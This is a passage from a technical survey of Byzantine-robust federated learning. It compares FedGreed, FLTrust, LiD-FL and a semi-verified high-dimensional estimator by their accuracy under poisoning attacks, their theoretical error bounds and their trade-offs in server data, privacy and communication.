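*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, presents a related method that divides the clients into a low-loss and a high-loss group and averages the low-loss one. The argument for both methods resembles the role of η in LiD-FL. If the server's estimate of any model's true loss is off by at most e, then the model with the lowest estimate, even if an attacker sent it, has a true loss at most 2e higher than that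 of the best honest client's model. One honest client is therefore enough, provided its model is good.

That condition fails when clients hold very different data, as some Fashion-MNIST results show. The experiments used ten clients, and the accuracies are averages over the rounds under attack.

| Attack | Data | FedGreed | MultiKrum | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, 3 attackers | very uneven | 77.8% | 59.8% | 73.0% |
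| Label flipping, 8 attackers | very uneven | 52.3% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Gaussian noise, 3 attackers | very uneven | 19.4% | 79.8% | 64.8% |
| Gaussian noise, 8 attackers | mildly uneven | 83.7% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Kritharakis and colleagues attribute the 19.4% to the poor performance of individual honest models. A client that has seen mostly shoes trains a model that does badly on balanced data, so a noisy model can have a similar loss and be included in the average. Confident mistakes make the ranking worse. With ten classes, a model that guesses evenly has a loss of 2.3, while one that always assigns 99.9% probability to shoes has a loss of about 8, even though it recognises shoes perfectly. Averaging several specialised models may give a good general one, but the greedy search has to start from a single model.

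The server in these tests also had far more data than the server in FLTrust. It used half of each test set for ranking, or 5,000 images, about as many as an average client trained on. Kritharakis and colleagues do not report how well the server would have done by training on those images alone.

### Using trusted data only where clients disagree

FLTrust and FedGreed judge whole updates. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, instead use the server's data only in the few directions where the clients disagree most. Their server computes a gradient g₀ from its clean examples and then does the following:

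1. It discards extremely long updates.
2. It finds the k directions in which the remaining updates vary most. If the variance is above a threshold in all k, it removes updates at random, with a higher chance for those that lie far out in these directions. It repeats this until at least one of the k variances is below the threshold.
3. It takes the result from g₀ in the k directions and from the average of the remaining updates in all others.

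If P is the projection onto the k directions and $\bar{x}$ the average of the remaining updates, the result is

$$P g_0 + (I - P)\,\bar{x}.$$

For example, suppose 20 honest clients send (1, 1), 80 attackers send (1, −5), and the server's small dataset gives a noisy gradient of (0.4, 1.3). The clients agree only on the first coordinate, so with k = 1 and no removals, the server takes 1 from the clients and 1.3 from its own gradient. The result, (1, 1.3), is closer to the honest clients' (1, 1) than either source alone.

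The lists can stay short because only about 1/γ groups as large as the honest group fit among the clients. The number of directions can stay small for the same reason, since the means of these groups span fewer than 1/γ directions.

With N clean examples on the server, s examples per client and σ² as a limit on the variance of single-example gradients in any direction, Liu, Huang and colleagues proved an error of order

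$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\gamma}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}\right)$$

if the attacker corrupts clients at random. If the attacker can choose its victims after seeing their updates, 1/√(γs) replaces 1/√s. They also proved lower bounds that match both results up to a constant, as long as N is not too large relative to s. The server's gradient alone would have an error of order σ√(d/N), which grows with the size of the model.

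The new bound avoids that growth only with at least about d/γ clients, a condition Charikar and colleagues also needed. It also assumes that all data come from the same distribution and that the attacker does not know the clean examples.

The tests used 500 clients, either 400 or 100 of them Byzantine, and 50 clean examples. In linear regression with 400 attackers, the method did about as well as two older methods when the model had 20 parameters, better when it had 50, and clearly better when it had 100. On MNIST, it generally did better than the older methods against 400 attackers but had only a slight advantage against 100. The paper shows these results only as curves.

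The theory does not cover most of these tests. It requires k to be greater than 8/γ, which is 40 with 400 attackers and 10 with 100, but the experiments used 5 and 2, respectively. The MNIST network has about 25,000 parameters, so with 400 attackers the theory would require roughly 127,000 clients. The experiments tested only random noise and sign flipping, so it is an open question how well the method withstands a carefully hidden attack.

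### Who should decide

The table compares what each method asks of the operator and the clients.

| Method | Source of the deciding information | Required knowledge of the honest share | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiD-FL | validation data at all clients | a lower limit | every client downloads and tests q + 1 models |
| FLTrust | about 100 server examples | none | one more update, computed by the server |
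| FedGreed | server examples (5,000 in the tests) | none, but at least one honest client | the server tests up to 2n − 1 models |
| Semi-verified estimator | 50 server examples in the tests | a lower limit | repeated search for the directions of greatest variance |

The natural way to test a model meant for particular clients is on their own data, and this is the main argument for voting, both in LiD-FL and in the two-phase scheme. How well server data represent the clients depends on what the operator can collect. For handwritten digits, 100 labelled examples are easy to obtain. Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on its Gboard keyboard to create such a dataset, though employees may not type like the public. For rare diseases, a representative set might have to come from the hospitals that joined a federated system to avoid sharing records. Mouri and colleagues object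 that storing any client data on the server violates a basic principle of federated learning. Data from volunteers or employees avoid that objection but may be less representative.

Neither approach gives clients the full privacy of secure aggregation, in which the server sees only averages. FLTrust, FedGreed and the semi-verified estimator all require the server to examine individual updates. LiD-FL exposes one client's update per round and all clients' votes.

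Voting requires clients to download more data. As written, LiD-FL sends each client three models per round at γ = 0.4 and six at γ = 0.2, so with a 4-megabyte model each client downloads 12 or 24 megabytes. But clients that took part in the previous round already have most of the list, so the server could send them only the new model and the name of the one it dropped. Uploads are small because only one client returns an update.

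Attackers can also corrupt different parts of the two approaches. In LiD-FL, they control their own updates and votes, and they can add fake clients to reduce the honest share. With 14 honest clients and 986 fake ones, the list needs 71 models, and only about one round in 5,000 picks both the best model and an honest client. Methods with server data do not need longer lists when fake clients are added, but they depend on one dataset. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if an insider poisons the root data or the operator collects poisoned examples from the internet. Keeping the examples secret also matters, so FedGuard is at a disadvantage because its server sends its clean examples to every client.

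An operator could combine the approaches by letting clients maintain the list during training and using trusted examples only once, to pick the final model. Charikar and colleagues estimate that a short list needs few trusted examples if its models clearly differ in quality. Attackers also could not learn about the trusted examples from earlier choices, since there would be none.
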